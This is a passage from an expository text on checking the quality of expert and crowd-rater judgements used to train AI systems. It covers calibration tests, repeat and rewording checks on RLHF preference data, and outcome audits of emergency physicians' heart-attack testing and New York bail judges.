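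The difficulty of the questions also affects the result. People who took Moore and Healy's quizzes underestimated their performance on easy ones and overestimated it on hard ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, paid 410 people, mostly students, to solve anagrams at three levels of difficulty, and asked them at several points to estimate their chances of success. Participants were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident as the task got harder. Practice did not correct this, and the researchers conclude that people learned to be overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

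An expert who always says she is 80% confident will look underconfident by 15 points on a set of questions where she gets 95% right, and overconfident by 20 points on a set where she gets 60% right. A developer who collects tricky questions because they seem more revealing will find overconfidence in almost anyone. The seed questions should therefore be about as hard as the real work, and it helps to report results separately for easy and hard questions.

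Regression to the mean can make an unbiased expert look overconfident. Suppose an expert faces 100 questions on which her true chance of being right is 90% and 100 on which it is 70%. She usually states the correct figure, but on a random quarter of each group she states the other one. Her "90%" answers then consist of 75 from the first group and 25 from the second, and 85% of them are right. Of her "70%" answers, 75% are right. She seems overconfident when sure and underconfident when unsure, though her average confidence and her overall accuracy are both 80%. A developer who looked only at the 90% answers would mistake this noise for bias, but averaging her answers to repeated questions would shrink it.

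Selecting experts by their scores misleads in a related way. If 100 perfectly calibrated experts each answer 40 questions at 90% confidence, the worst ten will get only about 82% right, purely by chance. If those ten then take a course on overconfidence and are tested again, they will average about 90% even if the course taught them nothing. The best scorers will also fall back to about 90% when retested. To avoid this error, a developer can use half of the questions to sort the experts and the other half to measure them, or retest an untrained group for comparison.

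Using too few questions makes all of these problems worse. Most of the panels that Colson and Cooke studied used ten. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time is seriously overconfident. With ten questions, she fails a test of her hit rate at the 5% significance level only if she misses at least four, and she has a 35% chance of doing so. With 40 questions, her chance of failing rises to about 94%. More questions take more of the experts' time, which specialists charge for.

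Experts can also game the test. Someone who knows that the developer counts hits can give nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one, and score 90%. Measuring informativeness only partly prevents this. Nine ranges as wide as the background score almost nothing, but one that covers a ten-thousandth of it can lift the average to about 0.8, above the 0.55 of the expert who honestly answered 30, 50 and 70. The wide ranges also stretch the background, which raises honest colleagues' scores and reduces the advantage. A version of Cooke's model that sets a new weight for each question is less vulnerable, because it gives an expert little influence wherever her range is wide. Cooke's rule makes honesty the best strategy only over a large number of questions, so a test of ten can't guarantee it.

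Paying for accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule does not always produce honest forecasts. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues decided against it because their participants also earned money from the outcomes they were predicting, and could have misreported their forecasts to hedge. An expert whose contract depends on passing also has a stake in the result, and may take care over anything that looks like a test and hurry through the rest. Developers should therefore mix the seed questions into ordinary work without marking them. They should also hold back the answers until the end, because an expert who learns that her first five ranges all missed will widen the next five, and the score will no longer measure how she judged before the test.

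## Asking again with the wording, order or context changed

Seed questions work only when the correct answer is known. When it isn't, a developer can ask an expert the same question twice, changing something that should not affect her answer. If a physician prefers one of two replies on Monday and the other on Thursday, the developer can tell that she was wrong at least once or had no settled view, without knowing which reply is better.

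### Four ways to ask again

| Check | What the developer changes | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Only the time, with other work in between | Noise, guessing or no settled view |
| Rewording | The words, but not the meaning | A reaction to particular words |
| Order swap | Which option comes first | A habit of favouring one position, or of stopping at the first acceptable option |
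| Random cue | A detail that should not matter, such as an author's name | Anchoring, or deference to whatever the cue suggests |

Repeating a question unchanged mainly measures noise, because nothing new pushes the answer in a particular direction. The other checks can reveal bias. If physicians score answers higher when a senior colleague's name is attached, their average score rises, and hiring more physicians will not correct it. The experiment that gave estate agents manipulated prices was a cue test of this kind.

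Raters normally change some answers when asked again. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who picks output A with probability p each time gives the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 90.5% when p is 0.95 and 62.5% when p is 0.75. Raters will therefore often change their verdicts on close pairs, so the repeats should include some pairs in which one output is clearly better.

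Repeats can also expose overconfidence. Suppose each question has two options, one of them right, and an expert reverses her verdict on 20% of repeats. When she reverses, exactly one of her two answers is right, so her accuracy on those questions is 50%. Even if she is always right on the others, her overall accuracy is at most 90%. If she says she is 97% sure on average, she is overconfident by at least 7 points. The gap may be much larger, because when her two answers match, both may be wrong.

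### Building the checks into data collection

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF data may not record genuine preferences, and they describe test designs at several prices. The cheapest repeats 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that raters don't just remember their answers. In their example, a developer buys 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 bill.

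They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who is guessing between two options, since she would match her earlier answer on 15 or more of 20 repeats only about 2% of the time. It is too few to rank competent raters, because one who matches her earlier answers 80% of the time in the long run still has about a 20% chance of scoring below 15 out of 20.

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing a second version of 10 to 15% of the items and showing each rater only one version. The developer then compares the average scores for the two versions, which requires no extra judgements. Both versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" are a fair pair, but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues allow two to four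 hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or at most about 14 seconds a pair. That seems far too little for medical or legal questions, where one word can change the answer.

To check for order bias, developers need only randomise which output appears on the left and record it. Without such bias, the left-hand output should win about 500 of 1,000 comparisons. If it wins 550, chance is a poor explanation, because that is more than three standard errors too many. Randomising also limits the effect of the bias on training. Suppose raters choose the sounder answer 70% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. In random order it wins 60% of the time, so the reward model still learns to prefer it, though more weakly. If the developer always puts a newer model's answers on the left, the reward model will treat the advantage of that position as quality.

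Cue tests need more judgements, because the effect has to stand out from the ordinary spread of scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 scores with the cue and 100 without can reveal a shift of about 6 points. Finding a shift of 3 points takes about 400 of each. The developer should keep the cued scores out of the training data, or attach the cue equally often to good and bad answers.

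### Repeats and rewordings in two public datasets

Few outsiders can run these checks on real training data. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Ghafouri and colleagues used two research datasets because raters rarely see the same item twice in most others. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

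Researchers used a program that measures similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. They counted the two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. A robustness check in the same paper, with 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, gave a rate of 54.9%. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM conflicts involved identical replies as well as identical prompts. In the other 71, the replies differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a reason to change the score.

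There were only seven PluriHarms pairs, and they had to meet a looser similarity threshold than the PRISM pairs (0.7 rather than 0.9). In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. Under the scheme in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 conflicts come from raters who correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. (The main text describes the scheme differently, but only the appendix's version fits the totals.) The 35.7% figure therefore considerably overstates the error rate.

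**The exact repeats.** The strictest test in PRISM uses 44 conflicts in which the same person scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but must give a score | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A stock reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
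| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the reply or the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

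The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion.

Constructed preferences are probably the greater concern for experts, because they mostly judge material with several qualities to weigh. A physician may score a reply highly when she is thinking about its thoroughness, then score the same reply poorly a week later when she is thinking about how it would frighten the patient. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters to score such qualities separately, or telling them which one matters more.

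The researchers could not observe what raters were thinking, so they classified each conflict by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content. This partly explains why all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar material were classed as non-attitudes. The filter also matched prompts, replies and models but not the rest of the conversation, and a reply that suits one conversation may not suit another. Because the analysis started from conflicts, it cannot show how common each class is among ratings in general.

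Three of the PluriHarms prompt pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired scores for them differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking how to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

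| Subject of the pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

When the question was reworded, individual raters changed their answers about as much for the app as for the reactor. The changes for the app cancelled out, as noise does, so the average barely moved. But the average for the reactor moved by 15 points, so a developer's result would depend on which wording he used.

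One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A nuclear engineer might not accept the reactor pair, since ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown system are different acts. Because there were only three such pairs, the 16.7% is a poor guide to how often rewording matters elsewhere. A follow-up survey found a similar effect, but its 15 participants are too few to settle the question.

### Inconsistent raters and lenient verdicts

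Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were more lenient. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and raters' inconsistency correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65.

To see whether this affects verdicts, they simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to its appendix, the verdict changes on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. The appendix doesn't show how 18.6% follows from these counts. If the percentage comes from adding them together, only the 17 changes are due to removing inconsistent raters.

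This part of the study did not use repeated questions. It measured inconsistency as

variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected from random sets of her scores

A theme is a kind of harm, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy, and each rater had to have scored at least five prompts in it. A ratio well below 1 means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The paper treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a rater who would repeat every score exactly can still get a ratio of 1 if she thinks harm varies as much within a theme as across the whole set.

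The link with leniency could arise in the same way. A strict rater may give nearly every prompt about self-harm a score close to 100, while a lenient one separates the worrying questions from the harmless ones. The lenient rater's scores then vary more within the theme, even if both raters would give the same scores again. Removing the lenient rater would make the system stricter, but the data don't show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. Showing her some of the same prompts again would test whether she is inconsistent.

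The developer could not have picked out such raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio varied more between themes than between people, which suggests checking an expert's consistency separately on each subject she judges.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one. They also note that inattention does not fully explain their results, since conflicts persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

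### When raters already know the system's answer

The AI system's own verdict is a cue that raters often see. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects people checking the system's work.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability for each option, discussed the question with a language model, and could then revise their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four correctly. A random half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

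People who read both arguments deferred less to the model. After the discussion, the odds they gave its original answer had risen about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and participants as a whole were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Reading both arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate by the Brier score, probably because deferring to a model that is right three times in four is a fairly good strategy.

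The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, updated their probability, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time, and the researchers had told the freelancers that they were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, which did not help.

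After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group of 39 people who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

Participants must have misjudged the evidence to some extent, because evidence points to the truth on average, and people who weighed it correctly would lose confidence in wrong answers over many questions. It is less clear that seeing the model's answer caused the misjudgement, since the questions were hard and online sources might have misled a non-specialist who had never seen the answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a randomly assigned group that did its research before seeing the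 model's answer. They recruited ten people who worked without any AI help, and these were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main participants. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 main participants, but two others did worse than nearly everyone. Because this group was small and recruited separately, its results are only weak evidence about what caused the misjudgement.

Neither experiment tested experts in the subjects they were judging, and a surgeon who knows the right answer may be harder to sway. A developer can easily test this by having a random half of the experts record a verdict before they see the system's, while the other half see the system's verdict first. If the second group agrees with the system more often, the difference measures how much its verdict influenced them. The same design can measure the influence of a first reviewer's label or a colleague's opinion.

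### Fatigue and distress

The context of a judgement includes the state of the person making it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) raised the question of how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) develop this into a hypothesis about stress, which they have not yet tested.

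They suppose that a rater's preferences depend on her state, meaning her mood, attention and self-control while she works. The reward model then learns an average over whatever states produced the data. For example, suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two replies half of the time, and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If 40% of the judgements come from strained raters, the warmer reply wins 56% of comparisons, and with β at 1 the reward model gives warmth a bonus of about 0.24. (These numbers are invented.)

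Strain biases judgements if raters are often strained and strain pushes their judgements the same way, even when each rater works independently. If it came and went at random and pushed judgements in no particular direction, it would only add noise. Raters who share the same long shifts and upsetting material may also err together, and checking whether they agree would then miss the problem.

Little direct evidence supports the first step. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, with less on people who compare chatbots' replies. Strain could affect the comparisons if the same workers do both jobs, or if the replies are distressing.

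Their proposed audit would examine the language of publicly available models for signs of this bias, such as intense emotional validation before any advice. They make five predictions, some of which can only be tested with companies' private data, and set out a pilot study. They have not yet shown that their measure of such language is reliable. Even a positive result would leave the cause uncertain, because raters may like emotional validation just as much when they are rested.

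A developer could test more directly whether a rater's state affects her judgements by showing her some items early in a shift and again late in the next day's shift, and other items late first and early second. Reversing the order for half of the items separates the effect of tiredness from that of practice. If the same raters reliably prefer warmer or more confident replies late in the shift, their state is affecting the data. The developer would need to record when the rater made each judgement, how long she had been working, and what she had just seen.

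### Consistent answers to the wrong question

An expert can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The doctor who overestimates every risk fivefold would probably give the same estimate if the question were reworded or the options reversed.

Consistent raters may also have misunderstood the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If each rater sticks to one reading, their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although a clearer question might remove it.

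Survey researchers have long dealt with this problem. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements, and that developers should hold it to survey standards. They find that current practice falls short of those standards in what the questions measure, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

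D'Alonzo and colleagues also regard RLHF as partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system may produce. This limits the comparison with a survey. A pollster tries not to influence the answers, whereas developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and often filter out disagreement. If a panel of lawyers agrees that cautious answers are better, they may be using their legal judgement or following a line in the instructions. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that companies now disclose too little about RLHF, and call for much more transparency.

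A developer can look for different readings of a criterion by comparing groups of raters. If cardiologists and family doctors score most answers alike but differ sharply on a few, they may be reading those items differently. This comparison can't detect a misreading that every rater shares. If every physician on a panel takes "safe" to mean "unlikely to lead to a complaint", they will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and will consistently favour replies that send the patient to a doctor. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their verdicts, which could reveal a shared misreading.

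## Comparing experts' decisions with what happened afterwards

Experts who judge consistently can share a mistake, and seed questions cover only what someone already knows. Many past decisions allow a further check because their outcomes have since become clear. The patient turned out to have the disease or not, and the defendant came to court or stayed away. Before training a system to imitate such decisions, a developer can audit them in four steps:

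1. Collect the decisions with everything on record when the expert made them, leaving out anything that arrived later.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from that record, using cases with a known outcome.
3. In cases the model has not seen, look for groups where the decisions depart from predicted risk, such as low-risk patients whom doctors tested and high-risk patients whom they did not.
4. Find out what happened to the people in those groups.

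The fourth step matters because an expert who disagrees with a model may be right. She may have noticed something that wasn't recorded, such as a patient's grey face. If so, most of the high-risk patients she passed over should have turned out fine. If many of them came to harm, she probably missed something.

### An audit of heart attack testing

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) audits how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The test is either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. During catheterisation, the cardiologist can also open a blockage with a small tube called a stent. A missed blockage can kill, but the tests cost thousands of dollars, and catheterisation can cause a stroke or kidney failure.

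The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They exclude people aged 80 or over and those already too ill to gain much from treatment. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested later had a stent or bypass surgery, which the paper counts as a positive test. The model learned to predict which tests would be positive from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit, including age, two years of diagnoses and laboratory results, and the main symptom recorded at reception.

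In a simplified form of the paper's theory, a doctor orders a test when

believed risk > (cost of the test − her own gain from testing) / benefit of treatment

A doctor who is paid for each test has a lower threshold for testing and tests too many people. But she still starts with the riskiest patients, so payment alone would not lead her to test low-risk patients while passing over high-risk ones. A doctor who misjudges who is at risk can do both. Finding both errors together is therefore evidence of mistaken beliefs, which the doctor's choices could not provide without data on outcomes. This audit would not detect every mistaken belief, because a doctor who overestimates all risks fivefold also starts with the riskiest patients and would look just like one with a financial motive.

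The model's predictions held up in patients it had not seen. Among tested patients, 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had a positive test, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer converted these rates into the cost of each year of life that testing saves:

| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,466 |
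| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest fifth | $46,017 |
| All tested patients | $89,714 |

A common limit for worthwhile care is $150,000. Testing as a whole looks like good value by that standard, but 62% of the tests exceed the limit. An auditor who checked only the average would have passed the hospital without finding these tests.

### Selective labels

The other half of the audit is harder because nobody knows what a test would have found in a patient who never had one. Outcomes are visible only for the cases an expert chose to test, treat or release, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system were collected under the decision system that people want to improve.

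For example, suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but in person 200 look ill and 800 look well. A blockage is present in 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. The doctor tests only the 200 who look ill and finds 80 blockages. A model trained only on the records and test results would estimate a 40% risk for all these patients, and so predict 320 blockages among the 800 who weren't tested. An auditor who relied on the model would conclude that the doctor missed 320 cases, when she actually missed 40.

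Random assignment can put limits on the missing outcomes. Suppose another 1,000 patients with the same record are assigned at random to a second doctor, who tests 900 of them and finds 115 blockages. Even if all 100 of her untested patients had one, her group would contain at most 215. The first doctor's group should have about the same number of blockages, so the first doctor's 800 untested patients had between 35 and 135, or 4% to 17%. That rules out the model's 40%. The two doctors don't need to think alike or want the same things, but the limits are useful only if one of them tests nearly everyone. Had the second doctor tested 600 patients and found 100 blockages, the upper limit would have been above 50%. Hospitals and courts rarely assign cases at random, but a rota or a patient's time of arrival can have nearly the same effect, known as quasi-random assignment.

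Mullainathan and Obermeyer found clear signs in their own data that doctors had information the model lacked. In the held-out part of the sample, doctors had found 266 positive cases. If the model's predictions were right, there were another 2,738 among the high-risk patients they had not tested, which the paper calls implausible. Some patients also had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the doctors could see but the main model did not use. Adding the ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for every one of the highest-risk patients without a test.

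### What happened to the patients nobody tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted serious heart problems and deaths in the 30 days after the visit instead of relying on predicted blockages. They used the model only to pick out groups of patients, so a poor model could have led them to miss doctors' mistakes but could not have affected which patients died. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is 2% or more. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% among untested patients whose predicted risk would have placed them in the riskiest tenth of tested patients, and 6.8% among those who would have been in the next tenth. These two groups make up just under 1% of the untested patients. The true rates may be higher, since the hospital's records show non-fatal events only for patients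 who came back to the same health system.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer give two reasons to doubt that the doctors recognised the danger but decided these patients were too frail for treatment. First, the untested patients they flag are 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients (57.8) and ten years younger than patients with a recorded reason against treatment. Second, a doctor who suspects a blockage orders an ECG even for someone who can't have surgery, because it is cheap and guides other care. High-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG still had serious events 4.3% of the time, so it seems their doctors didn't suspect a blockage.

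To learn whether more testing would have helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts. Some teams at the reception desk are more likely than others to raise the possibility of a heart problem, and a patient's team depends on when she arrives. For each patient, they measured how often other patients on the same shift were tested, adjusting for the hour, weekday and time of year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors, and their predicted risk differed only very slightly.

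Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among the riskiest fifth, it lowered the death rate over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or a third. (The paper gives 2.5 points and 32% in one place, and 2.6 points and 34% in another.)

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the paper's example of high-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening, 19.9% were tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest-testing ones. If the difference in testing were that small, most of the extra tests would have to have prevented a death within a year, which is hard to believe. A separate estimate in the paper puts the rates for the highest-risk patients at 32.3% and 5.8%, which would mean one death prevented for about every ten extra tests.

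The comparison also depends on shifts affecting long-term health only through these tests, but a more alert team might provide better care of every kind. Mullainathan and Obermeyer answer that better care in general would have helped lower-risk patients too, and they saw no such benefit. That is only partly reassuring, because patients at high risk of a blockage are probably sicker in other ways and have more to gain from good care. The comparison also provides no information about patients whom no shift would test.

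It is much clearer that some tests are missing than how many are. Depending on the assumptions, the extra tests would amount to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors already order. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same two errors in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. In those visits, 52.6% of tests were poor value, and the missing tests came to at least 17.9% of the current number. The Medicare records contain no ECGs or arrival times, so they could not run either of the stronger checks.

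### What the doctors overweighted

A developer who knows that doctors misjudge risk still needs to find out what a system would learn from them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared the information that predicts a blockage with the information that predicts a doctor's decision to test. Among a series of simple models with different numbers of variables, the one that best predicted blockages used 224, while the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49. The extra risk information in the larger model helped to predict test results but had no detectable influence on whom the doctors tested. The doctors weighted the 49 variables fairly well, and seem to have gone wrong mainly by neglecting many small clues that together carry a lot of information.

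Chest pain was an exception. It raises the risk of a blockage, but it raises the chance of a test by much more. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Symptoms in general had too much influence on who was tested, as did age and sex to a smaller extent, while past laboratory results and vital signs had too little.

The paper traces most of the effect to symptoms that are typical of a blockage, meaning that they are more common in people who have one than in people who don't. It is easy to assume that a typical symptom makes a blockage probable. Suppose 40% of patients with a blockage report chest pain, and 8% of other patients do. If 1% of all patients have a blockage, only about 5% of those with chest pain have one. In the hospital's data, the 7% of patients whose typical symptoms pointed most strongly to a blockage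 were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk warranted. For a patient of middling risk, that is equivalent to moving to the 98th percentile of risk.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive, because doctors can respond to differences the record doesn't show, such as how severe a patient's chest pain is or how the patient describes it. The finding still matters for training, because a system that learned from these decisions would also give chest pain too much weight.

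Adjusting such a system afterwards to order more or fewer tests would not fix the problem. Staff on low-testing shifts ordered fewer useless tests, testing 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts. But they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. When people rank patients badly, changing the threshold for testing changes how many mistakes of each kind they make but doesn't improve the ranking.

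Choosing more experienced doctors may help somewhat. For each additional year since finishing their training, doctors tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients slightly less often. This is a correlation, since the hospital did not assign patients to doctors by experience.

### Judges and the algorithm

Courts provide a similar test. In New York City, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe that outcome for someone in jail, so the labels are selective here too.

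In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released. Mullainathan, who worked on the study, later said it showed that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were signal.

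Averaging over many judges would remove most of the noise in their decisions, but not a bias they share. Kleinberg and colleagues also found such a bias, since all the groups of judges they compared misused the information in defendants' records.

But a judge who departs from the algorithm may have different aims. She might be more lenient towards the young, or care about violence more than missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues call the danger of scoring people on an outcome they were not pursuing "omitted payoffs bias". In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) adds that the comparison pools all the judges, so it supports conclusions about their mistakes only if they share the same preferences, apply them in the same way to all defendants, and have equally good private information.

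### Choices that no preferences can explain

Rambachan's own test examines one judge at a time, and asks whether any preferences at all, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced her decisions. It assumes that she bears some cost when she releases a person who then fails to appear, and some cost when she jails a person who would have come. A judge with accurate beliefs then releases everyone whose risk is below a certain line and detains everyone above it. The test doesn't specify where her line is, and it can allow her a different line for each race or age group, whether or not that is fair. But among defendants who are alike in those respects, she must keep to one line. This requires that

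highest failure rate in any group she released ≤ lowest upper limit for any group she detained

Each group is a set of defendants with similar records, and the upper limit is the highest rate at which the detained defendants could have failed to appear in court if released.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 young defendants with light records, detains 200 and releases 800, of whom 80 fail to appear. A more lenient judge, assigned similar defendants by the court's rota, releases 980 of 1,000, of whom 110 fail to appear. Even if the other 20 would all have failed to appear, the total would be 130. Subtracting the first judge's 80 leaves at most 50 of the 200 defendants she detained, or 25%, who would have failed to appear. Yet 40% of the young defendants with long records whom she released failed to appear.

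No single risk threshold explains the judge's decisions. The group she released missed hearings 40% of the time, so at least one defendant in it had a risk of 40% or more. The group she detained would have missed hearings at most 25% of the time, so at least one defendant in it had a risk of 25% or less. These rates already reflect anything she learned in the courtroom, because they describe the people she actually chose. Whatever her aims, she could have released some of the young people with light records instead of some of the people with long records, and had fewer missed hearings with the same number in jail.

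The test can detect mistakes only if two assumptions hold. First, some recorded characteristics must affect the judge's estimate of risk but not her preferences. If every detail of a defendant's record could change how much she minds jailing him, she could apply a different risk threshold to each record, and any decision would be defensible. Second, there must be some limit on how many of the people she detained would have failed to appear if released. Otherwise, all of them might have failed to appear, and she might have predicted this perfectly.

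Rambachan applied the test to decisions made between November 2008 and November 2013. The full sample contains about 569,000 cases and 265 judges, but he tested only the 25 judges with the most cases, who each had at least 5,000. That is still too few to compare defendants by their exact combination of characteristics, because the records contain over 134,000 combinations. He therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released, sorted each judge's cases into ten levels of predicted risk, and looked for contradictions between the levels.

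| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who fail, out of 25 | Judges who fail after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded characteristics | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

The last column corrects for the fact that a few of the 25 judges could fail by bad luck. After the correction, between 20% and 32% of them still fail, and Rambachan's headline figure is the lowest of these, "at least 20%". It covers only the 25 busiest judges, who may not be typical of the rest. It is also a minimum, because a judge who overestimates every risk in the same proportion, like the mistaken doctor, can pass.

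The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. Most of the contradictions came from defendants at the two extremes of predicted risk. Rambachan simulated replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's and scored the results on a measure that combines missed hearings with the number of people in jail. Replacing only the decisions at the extremes never made the results worse and sometimes improved them by up to 20%. Replacing all of the decisions could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how the measure weighted missed hearings against the number of people in jail. Judges who make mistakes in the extreme cases may still decide the other cases better than the algorithm would.

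Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe how a judge could fail the test unfairly. Suppose some defendants have family circumstances that the court does not record. If these make a defendant more likely to miss a hearing, and also make the judge more reluctant to jail him, she will release some high-risk defendants because of her preferences, not because she misjudged their risk. The test will still count this as a mistaken prediction. A failure therefore means that either her beliefs or the assumption about her preferences is wrong. They also warn that New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

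### When the recorded outcome is not the goal

These audits treat the outcome as the standard, which makes sense only if the outcome is what the expert was trying to predict. Choosing a better outcome can expose errors in expert labels that would go unnoticed with a conventional one. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than the grades radiologists give for the severity of damage. Because the model was not trained to reproduce those grades, its predictions can show where they fall short. If two X-rays receive the same grade but the model predicts severe pain for one patient and mild pain for the other, and such predictions match what new patients report, then the images contain something connected with pain that the grade leaves out.

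Such a result would not by itself prove the radiologists wrong, since they were grading joint damage and pain also has other causes. A model might also use signs of a patient's age or weight in the image. The developer has to decide whether the system should predict damage or pain before calling either label an error.

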